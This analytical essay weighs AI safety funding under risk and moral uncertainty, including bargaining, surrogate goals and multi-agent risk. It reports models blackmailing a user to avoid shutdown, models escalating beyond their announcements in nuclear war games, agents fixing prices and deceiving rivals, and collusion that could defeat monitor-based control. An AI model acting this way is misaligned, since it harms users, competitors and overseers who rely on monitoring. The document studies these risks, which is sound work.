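Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so both would usually prefer some deal to a fight. Private information can keep them from reaching one. Suppose Alice's and Bob's AI systems are disputing 100 units, and a fight would destroy 20 of them and leave 80 for the winner. Alice's system would win 70 percent of fights if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, and only Alice's side knows which it is. A strong system won't accept less than 56, while a weak one will accept 24. Bob's system could always avoid a fight by offering 56 and keeping 44. But if it thinks Alice's system has only a one in four chance of being strong, offering 24 gives it 63 on average, so it makes the low offer and risks a fight. Alice's system can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak system would make the same announcement.

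Another reason is that the sides can't commit to keeping a deal. If Alice's system will be far stronger next year, it can't credibly promise to respect today's deal, so Bob's system may decide to fight now. AI systems might solve this problem better than people can. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests that they could hand decisions to subagents bound by instructions that the other side can check.

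The same ability creates a new danger when the sides have incompatible ideas of what is fair. In DiGiovanni's example, two systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until later. Both may lock in the demand before learning that their demands conflict. A promise to back down in that case doesn't necessarily help, because it gives the other side a reason to demand more.

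A small game shows how often this might happen. Each system demands either 40 or 60 of the 100 units, without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20. If both demand 60, they carry out their threats. The table shows what one system receives.

| Its own demand | The other demands 40 | The other demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | −50 |

Each system does best to demand 60 if the other will demand 40, and 40 if the other will demand 60, but the game doesn't determine which should give way. If neither knows what the other will do, then in equilibrium each demands 60 one time in ten. Either demand then yields 49 on average, and both systems demand 60 and clash one time in 100.

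### Making conflict less destructive

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. In one version, called simulated conflict, agents who disagree about what is fair can still bargain as before and, if talks fail, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

DiGiovanni also describes two systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One insists on an equal share, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both keep their demands. If talks fail, they struggle for control without the device, which still leaves a loser but avoids the worst outcome.

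Making a clash less harmful reliably helps both systems only if their demands stay the same. Suppose the two systems in the game agree that a clash will leave each with 0 instead of −50. If they keep demanding 60 one time in ten, both gain. But a milder clash makes the higher demand more tempting, and the new balance point is to demand 60 one time in five. The next table shows the two systems' combined results, which total 100 whenever they avoid a clash.

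| Arrangement | Chance of a clash | Total if they clash | Change in expected value | Change in REU, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1% | −100 | – | – |
| Milder clash, same demands | 1% | 0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Milder clash, higher demands | 4% | 0 | −2.0 | −3.9 |

When demands are higher, the agreement does more harm than good for any funder with a k below about 60, even though it eliminates the worst outcome.

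DiGiovanni therefore wants each system to make the same demands it would make if the other hadn't joined the agreement. A stricter condition is that each system makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other wouldn't join. A system that demands 60 percent whether or not the other joins could meet the first condition but fail the stricter one, because it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known in advance. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. It would be harder to meet, because people who expect the agreement to protect them might make riskier decisions for years.

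### A surrogate goal in numbers

A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent learns to protect so that others will threaten it instead of what its owner values. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Suppose leaving would cost him $400, the advertisements would cost him $600, and his agent gives in half the time. If Alice always carries out her threat when refused, Bob loses $500 on average.

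Bob now tells the agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money, and the agent still gives in half the time. When it refuses, she burns the money and Bob loses nothing, so his average loss falls to $200. Alice does as well as before. In a conflict between powerful AI systems, the same substitution could turn a threat to create suffering minds into a threat to waste some energy.

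The arrangement fails if Alice doesn't believe that the agent cares about burned money, because she will go back to advertisements. It also fails if the agent responds differently to the two threats. If it gave in to only a quarter of the burning threats, Alice would do better with advertisements. If it always gave in to them, Bob's loss would rise to $400 and Alice would have more reason to threaten him. If the agent responds equally to both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so DiGiovanni would have the agent care slightly more about burned money.

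Timing also matters, because an agent that makes its demands after its owner is protected has less to lose from a clash and may demand more. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if they come before any other bargaining commitments. Real disputes also raise harder questions, such as how an agent that would have answered negative advertisements with positive ones should respond to burned money.

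Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can hold a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A good method should make a model respond to the threat to burn money just as it originally responded to the ordinary threat, and change nothing else.

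Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Retraining GPT-3.5 on examples worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it shifted the model's choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the retrained model.

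These results show that a surrogate goal is technically possible, at least for threats with an obvious harmless equivalent. The experiment had no counterpart to Alice, so it didn't test whether the goal would deflect threats. The models were also old, and the researchers had to adjust the prompts because some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones about as often as to real ones.

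### Training against spite

A surrogate goal also fails if Alice wants to hurt Bob for its own sake, since burning money would give her no satisfaction. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a second research agenda, on malicious traits in language models such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. It covers how these traits emerge, whether they occur in groups that carry over to new situations, and how developers could steer models away from them.

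Spite makes conflict both more likely and worse. If each system in the bargaining game counts every unit the other receives as half a unit lost, each demands 60 in 30% of cases, and they clash nine times as often as before.

Training a model never to retaliate would be a mistake, though. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes earlier tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous against hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players. Researchers could test for spite by checking whether a model accepts a loss to hurt a rival after the last round, when punishment can no longer influence anyone.

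Unlike most bargaining research, this work doesn't depend on the other side's cooperation. Removing spite from a system that would torture a defeated rival's people helps even if every negotiation fails.

### How language models bargain now

AI agents can already trade peacefully when the stakes are small and nobody makes threats. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling belongings on behalf of 69 employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Sellers with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker model didn't clearly notice their disadvantage. Research that improves bargaining skill may therefore do more to help whoever has the best model than to help everyone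 reach agreement.

Behaviour under threat looks much worse. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each of 329 turns, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from it. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements at low stakes, but often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 percent of those with one, partly because its reputation for restraint made its escalation unexpected.

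The design may exaggerate the danger, because the models were playing leaders in a contest that always had a winner, so conceding meant losing, and they may have been imitating stories about nuclear crises. Even so, Payne's finding that high mutual credibility sped up conflict is a reason not to assume that better commitments will bring peace. Models have threatened people as well as each other. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier tests in which some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

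In business simulations, cooperation between agents often means price-fixing. The testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price of $2.15 and immediately charged $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 identified price-fixing as potentially illegal but later moved towards it. It also set a profit record, so a company that trained models on profit alone would reward this behaviour.

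Training can apparently change how readily AI systems collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but earned less. Anderson writes that Anthropic had traced the earlier misconduct partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and removed that training for Opus 4.8. The improvement didn't last in the later Claude Fable 5, which formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

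Agents can also keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues on whether language models do this without being told to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), identical, patient agents raised prices by 22 percent running on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and by 57 percent on a newer closed model. Short-sighted agents on the closed model cut prices by 29 percent. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight reduced the collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure could keep colluding.

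### Could better cooperation do harm?

To avoid a war, two AI systems would need to exchange the same messages that help sellers collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) covers three failures: miscoordination (agents with the same aim getting in each other's way), conflict, and collusion. It also examines risk factors, including unequal information and problems of commitment and trust. Anderson, a strategist at the foundation, warns that training against one failure can encourage another. Agents that learn to be obedient team members may defer to a misbehaving group, while agents that learn to compete may threaten and exploit each other.

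Anderson describes agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic already coordinating with other agents in settings meant to keep them independent. If future systems colluded against people, they could defeat control methods that use one model to monitor another, which would make an AI takeover more likely.

A funder can weigh this harm against the benefit. Suppose a small project moves some probability from misery to the mediocre future but also makes extinction more likely. The added chance of extinction comes from the mediocre and flourishing futures, in proportion to their starting chances. On Project A's figures, the project is still better than doing nothing if that added chance stays below these limits.

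| Funder's k | Largest rise in extinction for each percentage point of misery averted |
|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 2.3 points |
| 2 | 5.5 points |
| 3 | 11.4 points |

The risk-neutral funder has the strictest limit, so a project that meets her limit is good at every level of risk aversion. But this holds only if collusion leads to extinction. If collusion sometimes led to misery instead, for example by helping a small group take power with a network of loyal AI systems, it would cancel part of the project's benefit.

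Better commitments are more worrying because they could make the worst outcome more likely. A system that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. If research on commitment increased the number of threats carried out more than it reduced the damage from each, a sufficiently cautious funder would reject it, whatever its other benefits.

DiGiovanni's answer is to aim to advance cooperative uses of commitment faster than coercive ones (differential progress). Safe Pareto improvements suit this aim because they are meant to leave each side's demands unchanged, so they shouldn't make an agent more aggressive or easier to exploit. CLR also plans to test models for narrow mistakes, such as making an irreversible commitment without considering safer ones, instead of training them to be better negotiators in general. It plans to keep its benchmark of research ability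 private by default, so that AI companies don't use it as a training target.

These precautions are sensible, but they can't prevent others from using published ideas about commitment for coercion. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) itself treats whether its work helps or harms as an open question. In a footnote to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR says it is developing tools to check whether interventions, including its own, would reduce the worst risks or could make them worse.

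### Will the systems work it out for themselves?

Much of this research may have no effect. Systems advanced enough to fight a catastrophic war may also be clever enough to find safe Pareto improvements without help, and DiGiovanni expects them to use such agreements by default. The case for working on these agreements now is that early systems, or the people in charge, could rule them out by mistake.

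For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult people, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. Someone who works on AI control may disagree, since a scheming system could try to trigger the exception.

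Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a conflict that would end in misery unless the AI systems used a safe Pareto improvement, and a 90 percent chance that they would use one even without further research. Research that raises the 90 percent to 90.5 would prevent one in twenty of the remaining disasters, but the chance that it makes any difference is only one in 10,000.

### How the three aversions score it

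In the next table, that one in 10,000 is the chance that the research turns a miserable future into a mediocre one. There is also a one in 100,000 chance that it backfires and does the reverse. The values are the same as in Project A's table. For the ambiguity-averse funder, the chance of backfire could be anything from zero to two in 10,000.

| Way of judging the research | Value compared with doing nothing |
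|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | +0.0099 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes, k = 2 | +0.0184 |
| Difference-making risk aversion, k = 2 | −0.0022 |
| Ambiguity aversion, lowest expected value | −0.0110 |

Aversion to the worst outcomes nearly doubles the value of the research. Difference-making aversion makes its value negative, as it did for Duffy's projects. Even if the research couldn't backfire, it would be worth only about a millionth of a point to a funder with this second kind of aversion. Anyone who isn't persuaded by the objections to difference-making aversion therefore has a strong reason to give elsewhere.

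The ambiguity-averse funder's objection is easier to answer with evidence. Judging the world as a whole helped her with the safety measure in the first section, but it doesn't help here because she doesn't know whether the research makes misery more or less likely. She would approve if researchers could show that the chance of the research backfiring was below one in 10,000, even if the chance of success stayed the same. General research on bargaining and commitment has the widest range, while work on spite probably has the narrowest, since it is hard to see how a less cruel system would make misery more likely, provided it can still defend itself.

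The most useful next experiment on surrogate goals would let capable agents bargain repeatedly with and without a surrogate goal, and measure whether threateners switch to the harmless threat and whether either side starts to demand more. If demands rose as they do in the bargaining game, funders should treat surrogate goals as a possible cause of conflict until someone finds a way to keep demands steady.

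## How do funders choose when unsure about both ethics and risk?

Better experiments on surrogate goals could show a funder how likely that research is to backfire, but not how bad a miserable future is compared with a good one, or how much extra weight the worst outcomes deserve. Rethink Priorities classifies such doubts as empirical, normative or decision-theoretic. In the tables for Projects A and B, empirical doubts are about the probabilities, normative doubts are about the value of each future, and decision-theoretic doubts are about k.

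Confusing one kind of uncertainty with another can change a funder's decision. Suppose she counts helping a person as one unit of good and helping a chicken as half a unit. If she is sure that chickens feel half as much as people, she gains half a unit for certain. If she thinks there is an even chance that they feel as much as people and an even chance that they feel nothing, the average is the same, but she is gambling. With the risk weighting r(p) = p² applied to the difference she makes, the gamble is worth only a quarter of a unit. For this reason, the model behind Rethink Priorities' fund keeps the chance that an animal matters at all separate from how much it matters if it does.

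Evidence can reduce a funder's doubts about the facts, but doubts about ethics and risk may never go away, so the funder needs a way to act on several views at once.

### Averaging by credence

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.5 that she should be risk-neutral, 0.3 that her k should be 2 and 0.2 that it should be 3. She can score each project under each view and average the scores, weighted by her credences. Project A, which raises the odds of both survival and misery, scores 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.3 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × (−1.54), or about +0.23. Project B, the safeguard, scores 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1.09 + 0.2 × 1.51, or about +0.93. She should therefore fund B, even though A scores twice as high as B under risk neutrality, the view she finds most plausible.

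The calculation assumes that a point of value under one k is comparable to a point under another. This is fairly easy to defend for attitudes to risk, because every REU evaluator values a guaranteed 10 points at exactly 10, whatever her k, so guaranteed outcomes provide a common scale. B also wins on a different scale. If the funder rescales each view's scores so that its best and worst options (including doing nothing) are one unit apart, B gets about 0.60 and A about 0.35. For A to win on the original scores, either a point under risk neutrality would have to count for more than 3.3 points under the other views, or the funder's credence in risk neutrality would have to exceed about 77 percent, with the rest still divided three to two.

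Ethical theories have no common scale. A theory that counts only human welfare and one that counts the welfare of all animals disagree about how good an outcome is even when it is certain, so a funder has to decide how much a unit of value under one theory is worth under the other. If she chooses the wrong conversion, the theory that assigns the largest values can determine her decision, however little she believes it.

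In an example from its own fund, Rethink Priorities gives 20 percent credence to a risk-neutral view that values the far future, and 80 percent to the same view with the most optimistic results discounted. Averaging the scores sends the entire $10 million to a biosecurity fund, because its score under the risk-neutral view is so large. On the published scores, averaging favours that fund over doing nothing if credence in the risk-neutral view exceeds about 4 percent.

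The same scores count heavily against AI work. The AI fund's loss under the sceptical view is about 25 times its gain under the risk-neutral one, so averaging rejects the fund unless the donor is at least 96 percent sure of risk neutrality. The two funds have similar aims, and the donor's doubts about risk are the same in both cases. Their results differ entirely because of the tails of two simulations, which are a weak basis for the decision because nobody can check them.

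### Voting and bargaining

A funder can imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it, rather than adding the views' scores. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users set up such a parliament, with delegates who differ in moral theories, values and attitudes to risk. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* distinguishes parliaments that vote from parliaments that bargain, and both from following one's favourite theory.

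Following the favourite theory would mean funding A, because risk neutrality has the highest credence. But suppose the funder splits her 0.5 credence in risk neutrality evenly between two ethical theories. Each then has a credence of 0.25, so k = 2 becomes the favourite at 0.3 and she funds B, even though she has only listed the same beliefs differently.

A vote between A and B would tie, since the risk-neutral delegates hold exactly half the seats. One more seat on either side would decide the whole budget. Voting doesn't need a common unit, but the result doesn't reflect how much each side has at stake. The risk-neutral delegates lose 0.6 points if B wins, while those with a k of 3 lose about 3 points if A wins.

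Bargaining accounts for the stakes without comparing units across views. In Nash bargaining, the delegates choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement, with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that delegate's view. Doubling one view's scores multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. If the parliament spends nothing unless it agrees, all the money goes to B.

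It is hard to decide what happens if the delegates don't agree. If each group would then spend its own share, half the money would go to A and half to B. The risk-neutral delegates would object to moving any more to B, and everyone else would object to moving any more to A, so the split would stay even. Real committees have rules for disagreements, but a single funder bargaining with herself has to make up her own.

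### Dividing the budget by worldview

Splitting the money among the views and spending each share by that view's standards is simpler, and it keeps a view from determining the whole budget just because the stakes are enormous under it. In Rethink Priorities' example, this method gives $8 million to GiveWell's global health fund and $2 million to biosecurity.

Although this compromise looks fair, money allocated under one view may fund work that is harmful according to another. In the example, the sceptical view's scores imply that the biosecurity fund is harmful, and that the harm from its $2 million is more than 10^24 times the good from the $8 million. Similarly, a funder who spends half her money on A, as risk neutrality recommends, and the other half on B raises the chance of misery by a quarter of a percentage point. Someone with a k of 3 would rather she had spent nothing.

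For its fund, Rethink Priorities runs six allocation methods, gives each a credence, and averages the resulting allocations. It also advises donors not to give any single method more than half of their credence. Averaging limits the damage from a bad method, but it is itself a method that a donor could reasonably doubt.

### Giving every credible view a veto

A stricter rule is to fund only work that no credible view counts as harmful. B passes, but A fails because it counts as harmful at both k = 2 and k = 3. B would even satisfy most people who care only about preventing suffering. It turns some extinctions into mediocre futures, which may add suffering, but it also prevents some miserable futures. Overall, it reduces suffering unless a mediocre future contains more than half as much suffering as a miserable one.

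The rule needs no common units and very little arithmetic. Its weakness is that the answer depends on which views get a veto. Each new view can only shorten the list of acceptable grants, and with enough views the list may be empty. Because the rule compares every option with doing nothing, doing nothing always passes, even if, on every view, some grant would be far better. A funder could deny the veto to views in which she has less than, say, 5 percent credence, but she would have to defend the cut-off.

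She also needs another method for choosing among the grants that pass. In an earlier statement, Rethink Priorities combines two of the methods. It looks first for options that are good under several decision theories, and otherwise suggests dividing resources among reasonable approaches. It argues that a person would need to be extremely sure of one theory, perhaps above 90 percent, for their doubt not to matter. Few people are that sure once they work out their confidence in each theory. Someone with 70 percent confidence in expected value, and 70 percent confidence that a close variant is right if expected value is wrong, still leaves 9 percent for all other theories.

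### A portfolio can pass when one of its grants fails

A veto on single grants may be too strict, because one grant can make up for the harm another does. Suppose the effects of A and B are proportional to their funding and add together. If a fraction s of the budget goes to A and the rest to B, the chance of avoiding misery changes by −0.01s + 0.005(1 − s). This is at least zero when s is at most one third, and the later entries in the running total are positive. A portfolio with up to a third in A is therefore better than doing nothing at every level of risk aversion, although A alone isn't.

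| Share of budget in A | First entry in the running total | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.60 | +1.09 | +1.51 |
| One third | 0 | +0.80 | +0.65 | +0.47 |
| Half | −0.25 | +0.90 | +0.43 | −0.04 |
| All | −1.00 | +1.20 | −0.20 | −1.54 |

With one third going to A, the budget adds 0.8 to expected value, compared with 0.6 if it all goes to B. A committee of risk-neutral and cautious members could accept this split as a compromise, since everyone prefers it to spending nothing. The cautious members would still rather put everything into B, so A's share only shows how much of A they can tolerate.

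The limit of one third also depends heavily on the estimated effects of A and B. If A raises the chance of misery by 2 percentage points instead of 1, or if B lowers it by only a quarter of a point instead of half, the limit falls to a fifth. If both are true, it falls to a ninth. A funder who can't estimate these effects to within a factor of two should stay well below one third.

She should also check that the effects can be added together. Rethink Priorities points out that one bad policy project can damage related ones, and that this matters most for AI funders because several of them may be trying to influence the same governments. A careless campaign for a survival project could turn officials against the safeguard as well.

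A funder can count other people's grants towards her portfolio only if her own grant helps to bring them about, for example through an agreement with another funder to pay for both A and safeguards. If the rest of the field already spends heavily on safeguards, those safeguards will exist whatever she does, so putting her whole budget into A would still raise the chance of misery compared with keeping her money.

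### When is it worth dividing the money?

Buchak, whose rule gives the REU figures, worked out when risk aversion is a reason to spread donations. In her example, a donor has $200 for two charities. Each $100 adds 2 units of good if the recipient's approach works and 1 if it doesn't. If both approaches have an even chance of working, a risk-neutral donor doesn't care how she divides the money. For a risk-averse donor with r(p) = p², giving it all to one charity is worth 2.5. Dividing it equally is worth 2.63 if the two charities succeed or fail independently, and 3 if it is certain that exactly one will succeed.

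Dividing a donation can also help with ambiguity. Suppose the donor knows only that one of two charities has a 25 percent chance of success and the other has a 75 percent chance. The expected value of giving everything to one charity could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5. If she divides the money, the expected value is 3 under every probability she considers possible, so she will prefer dividing it if she is averse to ambiguity.

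Other people's donations can reverse the advice. If others have already given $200 to one charity, and the charities succeed or fail independently, a donor who considers everyone's donations together does best to give to a different charity.

| Where her $200 goes | Value of everyone's giving, k = 2 |
|---|---|
| All to the charity others chose | 5.00 |
| Half to each | 5.13 |
| All to the neglected charity | 5.25 |

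Two other exceptions are relevant to AI safety. A cautious donor may want to give everything to one charity if it insures against a danger that already exists, which is why funders with a k of 2 or 3 don't want to mix A with B. And if uncertainty about the rest of the world is wide enough and has thick enough tails, Tarsney's dominance argument applies and she should choose the charity with the higher expected value.

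These results assume that the good done by each charity adds up, as lives saved do. Much AI safety work instead changes the probability of one outcome that everybody shares. Suppose control research helps only if early models scheme, and another kind of alignment research helps only if they don't. If each dollar changes the overall chance of extinction by the same amount in either field, splitting the money leads to the same chance of extinction as giving it all to one field. Under REU, only that overall chance matters, so caution about how the world turns out gives a funder no reason to diversify, even one who can't tell whether early models will scheme. Diminishing returns might be a reason to diversify, as might aversion to one's own grant making no difference.

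A funder must also decide whether she is choosing alone or as part of a group. If she is choosing alone, she should treat other people's giving as fixed and look for gaps. If all donors are choosing together, they should work out the best overall division of their money and each contribute to it. Buchak leaves open which view to take, but the advice for small donors is very different under each.

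### What Coefficient Giving says and does

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work that also advises other donors. Its *Hits-Based Giving* describes an approach that aims to maximise expected value, with no inherent preference for low or high risk. Under this approach, a grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Someone who applied r(p) = p² to the difference made would value the second grant at only 50 deaths prevented.

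The funder has some practical reasons for caution. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can favour lower-risk grants. Even a completely risk-neutral funder could share this concern, because it is a doubt about the facts. The funder also looks for projects whose worst plausible case is acceptable. This is closer to risk aversion, but it concerns the damage a single grant might do, and the funder gives no formula for what counts as acceptable. The funder doesn't require consensus, because compromises among many perspectives tend to filter out unusual ideas. A rule that gave every credible view a veto would filter them out on a larger scale.

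Coefficient Giving handles doubts about ethics by dividing its money among several worldviews. Its *Worldview Diversification* names four, focused on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. The funder divides its money partly because it thinks there may be no common scale for comparing them, and partly because the best opportunities within each are limited. It bases each worldview's share on how credible it finds that worldview, but says it has no precise formula. It accepts that the result won't maximise impact by any single standard.

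The same document argues that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors because they have no equivalent of bankruptcy. This is a good argument about a foundation's own survival, but it is much weaker for grants that could affect humanity's survival, where a loss may be permanent and impossible to offset with later successes.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that within AI, the organisation is spreading its bets and supporting work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". In context, the futures differ mainly in how AI develops and how soon. The letter doesn't claim that the work is also robust to different attitudes to risk. A grant can be robust in the letter's sense and still fail the running-total test. For example, if Project A improved the odds of survival whether powerful AI arrived in two years or 20, it would be robust to timelines,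 but it would also raise the chance of misery in both cases.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The 2026 grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and a recommended $70 million or more for Redwood Research, which works on control. Most teams hedge across different timelines, while one plans specifically for powerful AI arriving within a few years.

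Both of these large grants fund work that mainly makes extinction less likely. They look like a hedge because they cover different ways that AI could go wrong, but together they give little protection against a long miserable future. Nothing in the funder's stated reasons suggests that it chose them with such a future in mind.

The organisation has also sped up its decisions, citing urgency. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This makes sense if powerful AI is close, but fewer people have a chance to notice how a grant could backfire, which is a drawback for a cautious funder. For a risk-neutral funder, the missed harms probably matter less than the delays would. A funder with a k of 3 might want a second look at grants that could affect the worst outcomes.

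### What Rethink Priorities' fund does

Rethink Priorities includes formal risk aversion in the model that allocates its own fund. Its *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* lists several risk profiles besides the discount on optimistic results. One multiplies harmful outcomes by five, and another both discounts the best outcomes and multiplies the harms. Others use versions of weighted linear utility, which gives less weight to benefits and more to harms as they grow. Only some of the profiles affect the fund's current advice.

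Buchak's rule isn't on the list, although Rethink Priorities had earlier said it planned to use it. The choice of rule matters for long shots. Under the five-times profile, a project that might either avert or cause the same catastrophe must be more than five times as likely to succeed as to backfire. Under difference-making aversion with a k of 1.31, a project with a one-in-a-million chance of success had to be about 100 times as likely to succeed as to backfire. A fund can therefore call itself averse to causing harm and still accept many projects that Buchak's rule would reject when applied to the difference made.

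The profiles apply to what each fund changes, so they can't show whether saving the world makes a miserable future more likely, but they do affect how much money AI work gets. When a commenter suggested that the model's 40 percent discount on non-AI work was too small, Rethink Priorities replied that even a 90 percent discount wouldn't move much more money to AI, partly because a worldview must include a certain attitude to risk to favor work with a lower chance of success. The 40 percent figure came from informally asking several people in the field. Five of the model's 14 worldviews, with a combined credence of 30 percent, place no value on anything more than 100 years away, so they give AI work no credit for most of the future it might save, whatever their attitude to risk.

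Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund's first round distributed a little over $700,000 among all its causes. The recommended shares assume a budget of $200 million, so each donor contributes part of a much larger ideal portfolio. This fits the view that donors are choosing together. Coefficient Giving suggests that it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area. A donor who sees herself as choosing alone has more reason to do that, or to fund whatever the large funders have missed.

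In *Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities reports less confidence in how it divides money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear funds than in the rest of its advice. Dividing money within AI safety requires a different tool. *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* describes one that builds portfolios from the user's attitude to risk and assumptions about diminishing returns. It could be adapted to include separate entries for auditing, control and cooperation research, but someone would first have to estimate how each affects the chance of misery.

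### Longview and funders focused on suffering

Rethink Priorities explains that the AI entry in the model is Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. The fund's negative score under the sceptical profile is Rethink Priorities' judgement, not Longview's, and Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview. Longview isn't known to use a formal risk-averse rule of its own, and no AI safety funder is known to choose grants by REU or second-order dominance.

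The same is true of funders who focus on preventing suffering, although their grants may look as if they follow such a rule. Suppose a funder cares only about suffering and gives the miserable future a value of −100 and the other three a value of zero. Without any risk aversion, she scores A at −1 and B at +0.5, so she rejects A and accepts B. A funder with the original values and a k of 3 makes the same choices. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which also focuses on suffering, explains its priorities by the scale of the suffering it hopes to prevent. This is an ethical view that an entirely risk-neutral funder could hold.

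The two funders would respond differently to another kind of grant. Suppose a project made extinction less likely and a flourishing future more likely by the same amount, without changing the chance of misery. Every risk-averse funder with the original values would approve, because the project first-order dominates doing nothing. A funder who cared only about suffering would see no benefit, and would object if she thought even a flourishing future would contain some suffering.
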